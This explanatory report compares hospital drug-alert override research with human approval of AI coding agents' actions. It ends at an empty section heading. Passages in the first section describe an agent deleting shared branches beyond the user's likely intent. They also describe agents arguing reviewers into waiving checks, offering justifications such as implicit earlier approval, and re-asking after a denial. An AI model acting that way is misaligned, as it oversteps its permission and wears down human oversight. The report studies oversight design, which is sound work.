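# Will human overseers waive safety checks when capable AI systems argue against them?

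## What is a waived safety check, and what can hospitals tell us about AI?

A safety check is a point at which software stops or flags an action until a person, the reviewer, decides whether it may go ahead. The reviewer waives the check by letting the action proceed. Such checks are now routine for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. When an agent proposes something risky, the software often holds the action and asks a reviewer to approve it, and the agent can argue for approval. Records of how reviewers handle these requests go back only a few years. Hospitals have much longer records, because prescribing software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades, and researchers have studied the logs to see how the doctors responded.

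A doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A box appears on the screen warning that the two drugs interact. The danger is real. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) explains that the antibiotic is thought to block the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and also to disturb the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which clotting requires. In one study it reviews, of older people on long-term warfarin, the odds of going to hospital with bleeding in the upper gut were 3.84 times as high for those prescribed this antibiotic in the previous two weeks. Still, the doctor may have a good reason to prescribe both drugs, and the review allows for this by recommending close monitoring and possibly a lower warfarin dose.

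Now suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and asks to delete them. A check flags the command because the deletion would be hard to undo. The agent adds that the branches are stale and that the user has already asked for the clean-up. Most of this happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that received that instruction and issued the delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent's justification is added here, but the article gives a similar one, "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", as something an agent could produce.

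In both cases, a check is valid if it fired on an action that should not have gone ahead as proposed. Waiving an invalid check is harmless and even useful, since it lets good work continue. But the doctor and the developer see much the same dialog box whether or not the check is valid.

### How a prescribing alert works

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the system in 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's list of current medicines, using about 5,000 interaction rules. The rules came from commercial databases, and a hospital committee had reviewed and trimmed them over the years to reduce false alarms.

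If the software finds a match, the severity level of the rule settles what happens next:

- **Level 3** covers less serious interactions. A notice appears, but the doctor can carry on without responding.
- **Level 2** covers interactions likely to cause serious injury. A dialog names the interaction, often recommends a course of action, and lets the doctor cancel the order or override the alert.
- **Level 1** covers life-threatening interactions. The doctor cannot proceed without discontinuing the interacting drug.

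In hospitals, waiving an alert is called overriding it, which means the prescriber continues with the order unchanged. At Level 2, the prescriber must pick a reason from a short menu before the order goes through. They can promise to monitor the patient, promise to adjust the dose, state that the patient has already tolerated the combination, state that no reasonable alternative exists, or choose "other". In Boston, prescribing warfarin with this family of antibiotics triggered a Level 2 alert, and the pair was among the ten most common drug-class combinations in the sample of overrides that Slight and colleagues examined.

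Level 2 is a soft stop and Level 1 is a hard stop. The distinction used from here on is roughly that of Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018) in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. The user can dismiss a soft stop, usually by acknowledging it. A hard stop blocks the action, or lifts only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more broadly, for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, which would make the Boston Level 2 alert a hard stop. Anyone comparing results across studies therefore has to check what the user could do. The type of stop can also affect patients, since *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near-hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

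The University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium require more effort to override the most serious alerts. According to Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a prescriber there must type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert for a very severe interaction. A severe interaction triggers a pop-up that needs no formal override, and the rest appear in a ribbon on the screen. Even the alert for a very severe interaction is a soft stop, because the doctor who wants the order supplies both the reason and the password.

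Irrelevant alerts at Leuven arise because the software uses only drug names and some dates, which is much less than the doctor knows. It searches for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new order, so a doctor who stops one blood thinner and starts another gets a warning about two drugs the patient will never take together. It also warns about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but it doesn't check the patient's heart tracing first.

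### How an agent's permission prompt works

A permission prompt is a request by an AI agent that a person approve one proposed action, such as a command. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the process. Before a command runs, the software around the agent checks it against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Many commands that only read information run without a prompt. In Manual mode, most commands that change files or reach the network trigger one.

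Anthropic's example of the box has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes or no. When answering yes, the user can also stop the software from asking again about that kind of command, or hand later decisions to an automated reviewer.

A deny rule works as a hard stop and the prompt as a soft one. The prompt is softer than the Boston alert in two ways. First, the user can answer "Yes" without giving a reason. Second, the Boston dialog dealt only with the doctor's current order, but "don't ask again", for a shell command, usually saves a rule that covers future sessions in the same project, so one click can waive a whole group of later checks.

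The surrounding software enforces the rules whatever the model generates, so an agent can argue with the person at the prompt, but its arguments have no effect on a deny rule.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts its checks in a different place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, an area fenced off by the operating system, where the agent can edit files and run commands freely. Codex must ask before it edits files outside the workspace, uses the network, or calls a connected tool whose maker has labelled the action destructive. In its own deployment, OpenAI also uses lists of command patterns that let common harmless commands through and block or hold particular dangerous ones, which is quite similar to a table of drug pairs.

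### How common human approval is in agent products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Of these, 15 (71%) ask a person for approval at run time, mostly for single commands or calls. The reviewer often has little to go on. Some products ask for permission with almost no context, and others show the raw text of the command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. Diffs and written plans give the reviewer more information, but the products provide them for file edits and whole plans, not for everyday command prompts.

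The 71% is the share of products that offer the feature, according to public documentation. It does not measure how many actions a person looks at, and that number has probably fallen since. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim is now out of date. In the same month, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described a new option in Codex that sends approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a model would review actions by default on several plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, that default now covers interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Among the exceptions are organisations that use Anthropic's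 configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, whose sessions still start in Manual mode.

People still review some actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But a person who once approved a stream of test runs may now mainly see sessions in which the reviewer has already blocked several actions. That person would make fewer decisions, and they would probably be harder.

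### Where the comparison holds

AI permission prompts most resemble hospital alerts in how often they interrupt work. Anthropic estimates that developers answering permission prompts make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work and mostly about commands that are probably safe. A single request to reorganise a login module can set off dozens of prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician describes opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and being interrupted by an alert about resuscitation status, which is not the priority at that moment. People quickly dismiss alerts that arrive at such times.

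In hospitals, the result is called alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings caused by too many warnings or too many irrelevant ones. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions. Both terms are less precise than they sound. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) notes that alert fatigue is poorly defined and distinguishes two possible mechanisms: cognitive overload, where the person has too much work and too many signals to sort, and desensitisation, where the person has seen a particular alert too often. The two mechanisms need different remedies, since a lighter workload helps with overload but does little for a warning that someone has already dismissed two hundred times. Permission prompts seem likely to produce both. Research on bedside monitors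 has the same problem with the term alarm fatigue, which many publications never formally define, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

Irrelevant checks also tend to stay in place. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the staff who run a hospital's alerts acknowledge that there are too many but modify or retire few of them. The hospital counts an alert as successful if it works as designed, regardless of whether doctors accept it or find it helpful. An organisation that writes approval rules for its AI agents could easily fall into the same habit.

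### Where it breaks down

In a hospital, the machine warns a human who wants to go ahead. The roles are reversed with an AI agent, which proposes actions that a human is supposed to stop if they are unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

Unlike a table of drug interactions, an agent can also argue for its proposed action. For this reason, Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its automated reviewer, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the company tested also giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the output of its tools, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. This is weak evidence about people, because the reviewer is a model and the test did not separate the effect of the prose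 from the effect of the tool output. Yet a human in Manual mode still sees the whole conversation, including the agent's explanations.

A refusal also doesn't have to end the exchange. If a Claude Code user answers "no" and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the denial and continues working. It may find a safer route, which is what the design is for. But it may also return with a better-worded request, whereas a doctor who enters the same order twice triggers the same rule.

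The reversal of roles changes the effect of automation bias too, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor with this tendency obeys the alert and cancels the order, so in a hospital automation bias pulls against alert fatigue. A reviewer with the same tendency, looking at an agent's request, approves it. Fatigue and automation bias then push in the same direction. (If the check displays a warning of its own, the reviewer has two machine outputs that disagree, and it is less obvious which one wins.)

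Adding AI does not by itself change the old hospital arrangement, in which a machine warns and a human wants to proceed. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and takes on the liability if the tool was right.

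Hospital override rates therefore measure how often people waive a safety check when nobody argues for waiving it. The rate for AI oversight could be higher, because an AI agent can argue its case to a reviewer who may know little about the command beyond what the agent has said, and who usually wants the task finished. It could also be lower, because a doctor who sees an alert has usually already chosen the drug and must reverse that decision to heed the warning. The doctor has often examined the patient, too, and may know exactly why the rule does not apply. The reviewer did not write the agent's command and may find it easier to refuse. The hospital logs are not enough to tell whether the rate for AI would be higher or lower overall.

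## How often do clinicians override drug-safety alerts, and why?

Clinicians override most of the drug-safety alerts they see. Van der Sijs (2009) studied the problem in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* after doctors at a Rotterdam hospital complained that its new prescribing software produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often dismissed alerts unread. The resulting literature review, first published in 2006, found 17 papers on overriding, nine of which reported override rates. Prescribers in those studies generally overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. The main exception was warnings about serious overdoses, which they overrode about a quarter of the time.

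In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) gathered 44 studies, 25 of which reported how clinicians responded to alerts. Their pooled estimate, which covers only drug-interaction alerts, puts the average override rate at 79.8% (95% interval for the average: 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates at single hospitals ranged from 55.4 to 95.7%. The paper is a November 2025 preprint whose open review closed in January 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

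These two reviews can't show a trend, because the older one mixes all kinds of drug alerts. But *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) lists override rates of 88, 95 and 58% in early studies and 91, 94 and 96% in recent ones, so there is little sign of improvement.

Many of these overrides are reasonable. Alerts can also be useful despite a high override rate, because a hospital that shows doctors thousands of alerts can prevent some bad prescriptions even if the doctors act on only one in ten. Of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, although most of the studies fell short on quality.

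### Why the rates differ

The type of alert makes a large difference. In one teaching hospital from van der Sijs's review, prescribers overrode alerts at these rates:

| Type of alert | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 93% | 85% |
| Contraindication (the drug is unsuitable for the patient) | 85% | 73% |
| Overdose | 53% | 27% |

Severity is a less reliable guide to how often clinicians override alerts. In a Boston primary care study from the same review, prescribers overrode 85% of low-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 89% of high-level ones. Hospitals also set severity levels by their own rules, so "high" ratings can't safely be compared across studies.

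The setting matters partly because it affects how many alerts appear. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that the software in two Saudi hospitals produced 38 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for outpatients and 323 for every 100 ordered for inpatients. Part of the reason may be that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of drugs a patient takes. Five drugs make 10 pairs, and ten make 45.

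Even within a single ward, override rates can differ between new prescriptions and medicines a patient already takes. Van der Sijs had a pharmacy student watch six residents, who are doctors in specialist training, on two wards in Rotterdam. The residents overrode 89% of the alerts on newly prescribed drugs, but all 38 of the alerts on medicines that patients were already taking when they arrived. They may have assumed that an earlier doctor or pharmacist had checked those medicines. Those alerts were also milder on average, which could help explain the difference.

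A hospital can also choose how serious a danger must be before an alert appears. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts over three years in the Boston practices where a committee had trimmed the rules. In the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, prescribers accepted 8% of 7,098 alerts. The trimming probably explains some of the gap, but the Boston study covered primary care and the other covered inpatients.

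### Two ways of counting acceptance

Reported override rates vary partly because researchers measure acceptance differently. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found two methods. Some researchers divide the number of times prescribers clicked something like "discard order" by the number of alerts shown. Others also search the patient's chart for later changes. If a doctor dismisses a warning about warfarin and lowers the dose ten minutes later, the first method counts an override and the second counts an acceptance.

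Three studies measured acceptance by both clicks and chart review. The acceptance rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart review in one study, 26% and 41% in another, and 40% and 66% in the third. The override rate in the first study was therefore either 82% or 53%, depending on the method. On average, the chart-review rate was 1.94 times the click rate, but that average comes from only three ratios, ranging from about 1.6 to 2.6, so it would be unwise to correct other studies by doubling their acceptance rates.

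Counting clicks understates an alert's effect because it misses corrections that the doctor makes later. Chart review overstates the effect because it includes changes that the doctor would have made anyway. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

Studies also differ on whether monitoring counts as an override, though the right response to an interaction alert is often to prescribe both drugs and order a blood test. In the Rotterdam observations, doctors could have addressed about 46% of the overridden interaction alerts by checking laboratory values or drug levels. Some researchers count a promise to monitor as acceptance. Hussain and colleagues count only a change to the prescription, so under their definition a doctor who reads the alert, agrees with it and orders the right test has still overridden it.

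The way studies categorize alerts can also make override rates misleading. A Montreal study in van der Sijs's review reported that prescribers overrode 35% of interaction alerts but 84% of alerts in a separate toxicity category, which also contained interactions.

Some logs can't be used to calculate an override rate. The Rotterdam pharmacy log kept alerts that doctors had overridden but not those that had led them to cancel or change an order, so the student had to observe doctors in the residents' room.

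Counting "yes" clicks probably gives a better estimate of how many flagged actions are carried out for AI agents than it does in a hospital. A doctor can often amend an order before the patient takes the drug, but an agent usually runs an approved command at once.

### How an accurate alert produces mostly false alarms

The most common explanation for high override rates is that most alerts are wrong. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli et al., 2018) reviewed 17 studies and found that positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, was mostly between 20 and 40%. For drug-interaction alerts, it ranged from 1.6 to 48%.

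Most of an alert's warnings can be false even if its rule isn't bad. Riggio, Cooper and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Clinical Decision Support System to Identify Heparin Induced Thrombocytopenia*, tested an alert for a dangerous reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The reaction sharply lowers the patient's count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, yet it makes clots more likely. The alert appeared when the platelet count of a patient on heparin had fallen by half, or by 30% if the count was also below a set level. It caught 87% of the patients who had the reaction (its sensitivity) and did not appear for 87% of those who didn't (its specificity), but only 2.3% of the patients it flagged had the reaction (its positive predictive value).

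The reason is that the reaction is rare. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the problem. The hospital's figures imply that it was roughly 34 in every 10,000 admissions on heparin. For 10,000 such admissions:

- 34 patients have the reaction, and the alert catches 87% of them, or about 30.
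- 9,966 patients do not have it, and the alert fires for 13% of them, or about 1,296.
- The alert therefore flags about 1,326 patients, of whom 30, or 2.3%, have the reaction.

The alert actually flagged 2,338 admissions, of which 53 were confirmed cases. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right in about 98% of those admissions, but would have ignored the warning in all 53 cases. Even a much better test, with a specificity of 99%, would have flagged about 100 patients without the reaction for every 30 with it.

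The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent whose dangerous actions are rare. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a check stops 90% of the dangerous commands and 10% of the safe ones for review, fewer than one in a hundred of the stopped commands would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer in that position would learn quite quickly that it is nearly always right to approve the command.

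However, false alarms cannot fully explain why clinicians override alerts. In one early study in van der Sijs's review, prescribers overrode 68% of all warnings about drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, and 48% of the warnings that reviewers judged correct. The lower rate for correct warnings suggests that prescribers could tell the difference to some extent.

### Volume, repetition and disagreement

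The available figures show little sign that hospitals with more alerts have higher override rates, as we would expect if the number of alerts drove overriding. The hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* produced about 8 interaction alerts per 100 orders, and prescribers overrode 92% of them. In Rotterdam, 34 of every 100 orders set off an alert of some kind, and the override rate was 91%. The two Saudi hospitals together produced about 87 alerts per 100 drugs, and the override rate was 95%. Van der Sijs also saw no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate in the early studies, but had few to compare. This comparison is crude because the hospitals differ in many other ways and the first hospital's alert figure counts only interaction alerts. The number of alerts could still affect overriding within a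 hospital, or overriding could increase once alerts pass some threshold that all of these hospitals have exceeded.

Repetition is a better-supported explanation for overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about common painkillers, based on genes that affect how a patient's body handles them. Clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert, and more likely to accept one after a long gap between prescriptions, with the cutoff at about 409 days. The pattern alone does not show whether they were tuning out a familiar warning or making an informed decision. The alerts also appeared for refills, and a doctor has good reason to continue a drug that the patient has already taken without trouble.

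In Rotterdam, 20 interaction alerts accounted for 76% of all interaction overrides. The most frequent one concerned two kinds of blood-pressure medicine, ACE inhibitors and diuretics. The combination can cause a severe drop in blood pressure, but only when a doctor adds the ACE inhibitor for a patient who already takes the diuretic. The software did not account for this order, so the alert was irrelevant in most cases, and doctors overrode it about 281 times a month.

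Van der Sijs then tested how 18 residents handled such an alert when it was correct. Under time pressure, the residents entered 36 orders for six invented patients, including the rare sequence in which the warning applied. Fifteen handled it wrongly. Several thought monitoring the patient's blood pressure was enough, and others said the two drugs were a standard combination. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how, more generally, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings.

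Of the 63 alerts the residents handled wrongly, van der Sijs traced 40 to rules of thumb that were false or did not fit the case, 15 to faulty reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, and only 8 to acting without thinking. The screen design probably caused some of those 8 errors. When one order set off two interaction alerts, the second replaced the first in the same window, and three doctors dismissed it without noticing that it was new.

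Disagreement alone can therefore lead clinicians to override alerts. Prescribers in the earlier surveys said that the treatment was too important to change, that they trusted their own knowledge or another source, or that the patient resisted a change. One surgical resident in Rotterdam thought that judging drug interactions was not a surgeon's job. A clinician who overrides for one of these reasons may be wrong but isn't necessarily tired, and showing them fewer alerts would not change their belief.

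The simulation lasted about 45 minutes and contained 13 alerts, so it could show the habits doctors brought from the wards but not the effect of a long day of interruptions.

### Does alert fatigue explain the rates?

Doctors do report alert fatigue. Five of the 18 residents made remarks that van der Sijs classed as signs of it, and the interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggest that junior doctors suffer more than senior ones. It is harder to show that fatigue causes the overrides, because researchers rarely specify what counts as fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

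*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. Under that definition, using fatigue to explain high override rates is circular unless fatigue is measured separately from overrides.

The heparin study shows how easily researchers can default to fatigue as an explanation. After the hospital introduced the alert, the median time before doctors stopped heparin rose from 1.3 days to 2.9. The delay was no longer statistically significant when Riggio and colleagues adjusted for how long patients had taken heparin and how far their platelets had fallen, but they suggested that tens of thousands of mostly false alerts had desensitised the doctors.

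Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should produce a recognisable pattern of overrides. On the usual account, a fatigued clinician dismisses alerts whether or not they are relevant. Override rates should then be similar for every type of alert, and the share of overrides that are mistakes should be highest for the type that is most often valid. Suppose a doctor dismisses 90% of alerts of each type unread, and that 60% of allergy alerts but only 10% of duplicate-order alerts are valid. Then 60% of the doctor's allergy overrides are mistakes, compared with 10% of the duplicate-order overrides.

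Ray and colleagues cite an outpatient study with a different pattern, in which override rates varied significantly by alert type. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underestimated interaction alerts in particular, through misjudgement or because the alerts were badly designed. If so, the alerts should make the severity clearer. When clinicians are worn out by alerts, the hospital should make them more specific so that fewer appear, but removing alerts for a danger that clinicians already underestimate could hide real dangers.

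By this test, general fatigue explains little of the evidence. Prescribers at the teaching hospital overrode 93% of mild interaction alerts but 27% of serious overdose alerts, which does not fit the pattern of people who have stopped reading. The Rotterdam residents do not fit it either. All 18 correctly handled an order for a thousand times the right dose of the heart drug digoxin, and most corrected it before the alert could appear.

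The test has weaknesses, though. Similar rates across types could mean that all the alerts are equally poor. Different rates do not rule out fatigue, because a clinician can become desensitised to one type of alert and stay attentive to others. One of the residents whose remarks suggested fatigue said of interaction alerts, "you simply skip them", and added, "I only cancel orders in case of overdose alerts." Under Ray and colleagues' test, that difference would be evidence against fatigue, but it is also what desensitisation to a particular alert, one of the two mechanisms that Ancker and colleagues distinguish, would produce. Fatigue could also raise every rate without removing the differences between types.

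A comparison over time would be more informative. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. Nobody has validated this measure yet. An organisation that deploys AI agents could collect such a baseline from the start by having experts grade a sample of its reviewers' early decisions. The closest evidence from older hospital research is a five-year study of allergy alerts in van der Sijs's review, in which the override rate rose from about 50% to 75%. Growing fatigue would produce such a rise, but the study counted all overrides together, so the cause could also be more false alarms that doctors were right to dismiss.

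## How many overrides are mistakes, and do the stated reasons hold up?

An override rate shows how often clinicians dismiss warnings, but many of those dismissals are correct. To find the mistakes, researchers judge a sample of overrides against written criteria, often years later, and count an override as inappropriate if it doesn't meet them.

### How researchers judge an override

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys, in the same 36 Boston practices where Slight and colleagues studied interaction alerts. Six clinicians wrote criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate, tried them on 50 overrides and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of cases. A researcher then checked each patient's record for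 kidney function over six months, any evidence for the prescriber's stated reason, and any substitute drug the prescriber had already tried. A physician reviewed every case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the alert's cutoff.

Researchers usually report how well the reviewers agreed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

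κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), two reviewers agreed on 94% of overrides, and the final verdict was that 66% were appropriate. Two people who each labelled 66% appropriate at random would agree about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is therefore (0.94 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Poly, Islam and colleagues found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies they reviewed for *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020).

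High agreement shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong, and the choice of criteria matters a lot. The "Inaccurate warning" study looked at alerts that prescribers in six intensive care units overrode, picking that phrase as the reason. Its reviewers called a drug-interaction override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare that harm was. By that standard, all 15 interaction overrides were inappropriate. Yet in another study, apparently of the same units in an overlapping period, reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues. Most of the alerts in both studies concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

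This gap exists partly because the first study covered only warnings that the prescriber had called inaccurate. It probably also comes from the question the reviewers were asking, because a doctor can be right to prescribe both drugs and watch the patient's heart tracing even when the warning is accurate.

Reviewers also work from the chart, so a doctor who warned the patient in conversation but wrote nothing down may look careless. A sample of recorded overrides can also miss some. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert then entered the same prescription again, and it counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

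An organisation that grades its reviewers' approvals of AI actions would have one advantage over these researchers, because it can log everything the reviewer saw at the prompt. It would still have to set its criteria before grading, and preferably before anyone knows how the approved actions turned out.

### Which types of override are usually right

Poly and colleagues gathered 23 studies from 2000 to 2019. Reviewers judged 29.4 to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the type of alert. The review's summary gives ranges of 63.4 to 100% for allergy alerts and 0 to 95% for interaction alerts. Its results table gives narrower ranges, 83 to 100% and 0 to 84%, and the 0% comes from the 15 "Inaccurate warning" overrides. By either set of figures, clinicians are mostly right to override allergy alerts, but the results for interaction alerts vary too much to summarise in one number.

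Poor allergy records explain much of the difference. Reviewers in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* judged 40 of 48 allergy overrides appropriate, 30 of them because the patient had already tolerated the drug. In another case, someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which later set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. Doctors corrected only one of the allergy records during the patients' stays, so the rest could keep producing the same false alerts.

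The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. At the two Saudi hospitals studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reviewers judged 84% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, but only 62% and 43% of overrides of the system's two kinds of drug-allergy alert.

A low share of appropriate overrides doesn't necessarily mean many mistakes, because it doesn't measure how often clinicians override. The intensive care study with the 82% figure shows this. The first two columns below come from Poly and colleagues, and the last is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged wrong.

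| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |

Doctors almost never dismissed the warnings about older patients, but they were usually wrong when they did. They were usually right to dismiss kidney warnings, but they dismissed nearly all of them, so they made about six times as many mistakes per alert as they did with the warnings about older patients. The figures in the last column are rough because the reviewers graded only selected kinds of alert within each type, and only 41 dose overrides.

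The review's 23 studies also provide fewer than 23 independent sources of evidence. Its table gives an appropriateness figure for only 15 of them, and 12 of those 15 share a co-author, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Several cover the same clinics in the same years.

### Promises to monitor in the Boston practices

Unlike most researchers, Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers did what they had said they would do. Prescribers in the Boston practices had overridden 14,966 of 24,849 interaction alerts (60.2%). The researchers selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts, then randomly sampled eight overrides from each, 496 in total.

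A physician and a pharmacist first screened the sample for dangerous drug pairs. They rejected overrides that allowed pairs such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply, and methotrexate with trimethoprim, which can suppress the bone marrow. They judged 338 overrides (68.2%) appropriate and 158 inappropriate. The most common risks among the 158 were a sharp fall in blood pressure (45) and serotonin syndrome (34), a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system. Of the 62 prescribers, 37 had wrongly overridden at least three of their eight alerts.

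A pharmacist then read the records for the 338 appropriate overrides. Where the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, the pharmacist checked whether the right test had been ordered in time. The limit was three days for a methotrexate level, three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need, and twelve weeks for an enzyme that signals muscle damage. Prescribers had kept the promise in 43 of 121 cases (35.5%).

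The published counts can be broken down by reason. The "all other" row and the two 100% pass rates at the first stage follow from the totals.

| Stated reason | Overrides | Passed the first screening | Also held up in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | 43 |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | 21 |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | 63 |
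| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| All other | 36 | 24 | 17 |
| Total | 496 | 338 | 214 |

So 214 of the 496 overrides, or 43%, were both appropriate and followed through. But that total mixes strict tests with lenient ones. An unexplained "other" passed if the pharmacist could find a potential reason in the notes. "Already tolerated" passed if five half-lives of the newer drug had gone by. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and after five of them a regularly taken drug has reached about 97% of its steady level. The patient had therefore taken the combination long enough for an interaction to appear, but could still have been harmed by it.

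The 68.2% also looks too high, because every override marked "already tolerated", or "other" with no explanation, seems to have passed the first screening regardless of the drugs involved. Prescribers promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 302 overrides, but only 64 of these (21%) were both appropriate and followed by the promised action. Experience did not improve follow-through. Staff physicians accounted for 61% of the appropriate overrides that lacked follow-through and 31% of those that had it.

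None of these percentages describes all 14,966 overrides, because the sample came entirely from the heaviest overriders. They may be more careless than the typical prescriber, though Cho and colleagues' study of kidney alerts in the same practices gives some reason to doubt it. In that study, 28.4% of overrides by the heaviest overriders were appropriate, compared with 31.6% of those by other prescribers. However, the other prescribers still overrode 79% of their kidney alerts, so the comparison is weak evidence about prescribers who usually comply.

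The panel's judgment is a bigger source of uncertainty. Poly and colleagues list another Boston study of outpatient interaction alerts from the same three years, with the same 60.2% override rate. Its reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. If that figure is right, two panels reviewing samples of what seem to be the same alerts disagreed about more than half of them.

### What clinicians give as a reason

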